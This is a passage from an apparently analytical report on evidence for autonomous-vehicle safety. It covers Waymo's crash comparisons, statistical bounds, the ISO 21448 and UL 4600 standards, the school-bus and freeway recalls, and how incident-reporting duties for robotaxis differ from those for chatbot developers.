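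The same calculation works for other units, but the choice of unit matters because ten thousand images of horses are good evidence about horses and little evidence about ladders. If a detector passes its tests on all 12 withheld categories, n is 12. By the exact form of the bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/12), the detector could still fail on up to 22% of new categories. This assumes that the withheld categories are a random sample of future surprises.

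### Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so comparing them takes fewer miles. Waymo's own researchers have made several such comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues at the company. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes another, which Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re produced together using insurance claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, released an independent study in July 2026, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

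| Who made the comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, Waymo (2024) | 7.1 million | 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes, 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury |
| Waymo and Swiss Re (2024) | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for bodily injury |
| IIHS (2026) | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
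| Waymo (to June 2026) | About 271 million | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injury or worse |

Waymo says the 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies about 3 for its cars and about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance can strongly affect a count that small, but a true average of more than about nine would rarely produce so few. The reduction is therefore probably at least 85%, if the human benchmark is right. Because Waymo's cars are newer than most, the insurance study also compared them with recent cars that have driver-assistance features. Claims were still 86% and 90% lower.

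The IIHS result is the best evidence that the advantage does not depend on Waymo's choice of methods. Austin was an exception, with a higher rate than for human drivers. That figure is probably based on few miles, because Waymo opened its Austin service to the public only in 2025, after the study period. Analysts have raised another limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

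A fleet can have a good average safety record and still fail repeatedly in one situation. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes, 5 of them around school buses, and a robotaxi fleet has 190, 50 of them around school buses. The fleet's total is 81% lower, but it is ten times as dangerous near a school bus. Breaking the figures down helps with common situations. Kusano and colleagues did this in 2025 for eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This kind of breakdown would not have revealed Waymo's problem with school buses, because none of the known cases ended in a collision. It could also miss the company's freeway failures, since an earlier version of Waymo's comparison used human crash rates for surface streets.

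### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 ask for

Engineers have written safety standards for hazards that no list contains. Older car safety standards such as ISO 26262 deal mainly with malfunctions, for example a computer that loses power. But in many of the failures in this report, every component worked. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It applies when a car works as designed, but the design or the performance of its sensors and software is not good enough for the situation.

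ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, that could turn a limitation of the car into dangerous behaviour. For known hazardous situations, they can redesign the car or restrict where it drives, then test the result. To turn unknown hazardous situations into known ones, they search using long drives, randomised simulation and reports from cars in service. The standard allows some unknown hazardous situations to remain, but the company must set a criterion for acceptable risk and give evidence that the remaining risk meets it. That evidence can include estimates like Good–Turing and 3/n.

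UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, centres on the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For example, it might claim that a self-driving car stays stopped while a school bus displays its signals. The company would then need evidence that the car recognises buses of every make from every direction, and that neither another software rule nor a remote agent's mistake can override the stop. The standard lists many things a company must consider, but sets no pass mark or minimum mileage.

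UL 4600 relies on checking the safety case after release to deal with unknown hazards. The company attaches a measurable indicator to each claim, such as the number of school buses wrongly passed per 10,000 encounters. If the number exceeds the limit in the safety case, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt, and the company has to find out why. This is a stricter test than the crash rate, but it still depends on somebody having made a claim about school buses, so independent assessors look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

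### The school-bus recall and what followed

Waymo's recall filing attributes its school-bus fault to a combination of an old feature and a new one. The old feature was meant to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a loading bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Testing the new prediction method alone could have missed this, which is a good reason to rerun old tests on every release.

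News reports and a school district's cameras helped reveal that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's first evaluation on 17 October, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. In the Atlanta case it describes, a car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while children were getting off. In Austin, the school district's cameras recorded 19 cases. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a fix, whether it would stop driving at school times as the district wanted, and whether it planned a recall.

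Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized keeping out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. When Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, all of them already had the repair. The company considered the repair sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

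The timing of earlier cases already gave reason to doubt that the repair covered everything. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first was in May, it happened months before the release that Waymo blamed.

Waymo brought two cars to Austin and tested them for four hours with seven school buses of different makes. Afterwards, "they had another two or three violations", a district official told School Transportation News. By late January the district had counted 23 cases, according to Education Week (2026). On 12 January a car had passed a bus after a remote agent wrongly replied that the bus's signals were off. The November repair had changed the car's priorities, so it could have worked as Waymo intended without preventing this. Violations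 that look the same on a stop-arm camera may have unrelated causes.

Assistant Chief Pickford of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, and added, "The Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because the district was comparing one driver with a whole fleet. But a fleet does differ from a human driver, because all its cars run nearly the same software. A repair reaches thousands of cars at once, and if it is incomplete, the same fault remains in all of them.

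On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

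Without the totals, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and about four months passed between the repair and March. If there were 10 incidents in the first period and 12 in the second, most came after the repair, yet the weekly rate fell from 1.1 to 0.7. The repair would have helped without fully fixing the problem. Fleet size and school holidays also affect these rates, so the best measure is the share of encounters with loading buses in which the car drove past.

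The 3/n rule gives the number of encounters a convincing check would need. If the two test cars in Austin had each met a bus once a minute for four hours without an error, those 480 encounters would be enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 160. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 error-free encounters. A fleet that met 200 loading buses every school day would need 150 days, most of a school year. Waymo's months without a citation may be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many buses its cars met. Those months also include the summer holidays, and a car can pass a loading bus without getting a citation.

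The NTSB is still investigating the cause of the Austin incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo's repair for freeway construction zones also proved incomplete. Waymo finished updating its cars in June 2026, but eight more entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive. Three more entered a coned-off work area on 9 November, and the company tightened the restrictions. California then barred its cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the country. On 19 November it filed a new recall for closed lanes, but the final repair was still unfinished, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Nobody was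 hurt in these cases. The 6 November restrictions had the same weakness as a repair, because they worked only where Waymo had correctly predicted that a car might meet a closed lane.

### Reporting duties for cars and chatbots

A regulator can question Waymo's repairs because US law makes the company file reports. Chatbot developers have far fewer duties of this kind.

| | Robotaxi company in the US | Chatbot developer |
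|---|---|---|
| Somebody is seriously hurt | Must report the crash to NHTSA within days | Must report serious incidents to the EU if its model is among the most capable; no general US federal duty |
| An error hurts nobody | Must report a crash if property damage exceeds about $1,000; without a crash, must report only what it determines to be a safety defect | Usually no duty |
| Correction | Must remedy a safety defect free of charge | In the EU, must keep personal data accurate; no general duty to correct other false statements |
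| Public record | Crash data and recall reports | No equivalent |

A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, as the agency recorded when it opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026). But the order covers only crashes, so a company does not have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything. The recall rules can cover such behaviour, but only if the company decides, or NHTSA establishes, that it is a safety defect. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded passes that the order did not require the company to report.

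The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health or property. A false answer that contributed to a death could qualify if the developer learned of it and could establish the connection, but citations that a chatbot invented for a lawyer probably would not. California's 2025 law on frontier models also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but these are dangers such as stolen models, loss of control and catastrophes that could kill more than 50 people, so the law doesn't cover ordinary confident errors. US makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, but a company that offers a chatbot for general information usually isn't classified as one.

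The EU's data-protection law comes closest to requiring companies to correct hallucinations. In 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure and OpenAI said it could not correct the date. The law covers only information about people, so it would not help a user who was told about an imaginary campus.

Incident counts would also need to be divided by a measure of how much the system is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars, whose monthly mileage in California is public. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time, while the number per million miles fell, though neither trend was statistically clear. The paper notes that its incidents came from several places and its miles only from California. For chatbots, even a rough version of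 this calculation is usually impossible, because developers do not publish how many medical or legal questions their products answer.

Even without a legal duty, a developer can treat a reported hallucination as a defect and add the question to a permanent set of tests that it runs on every release. The tests need to include rewordings of the question, because a chatbot may learn to reject one question about the lakeside campus and still invent an opening date when the user phrases it differently. If the chatbot handles 300 varied rewordings correctly, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate for similar ones.
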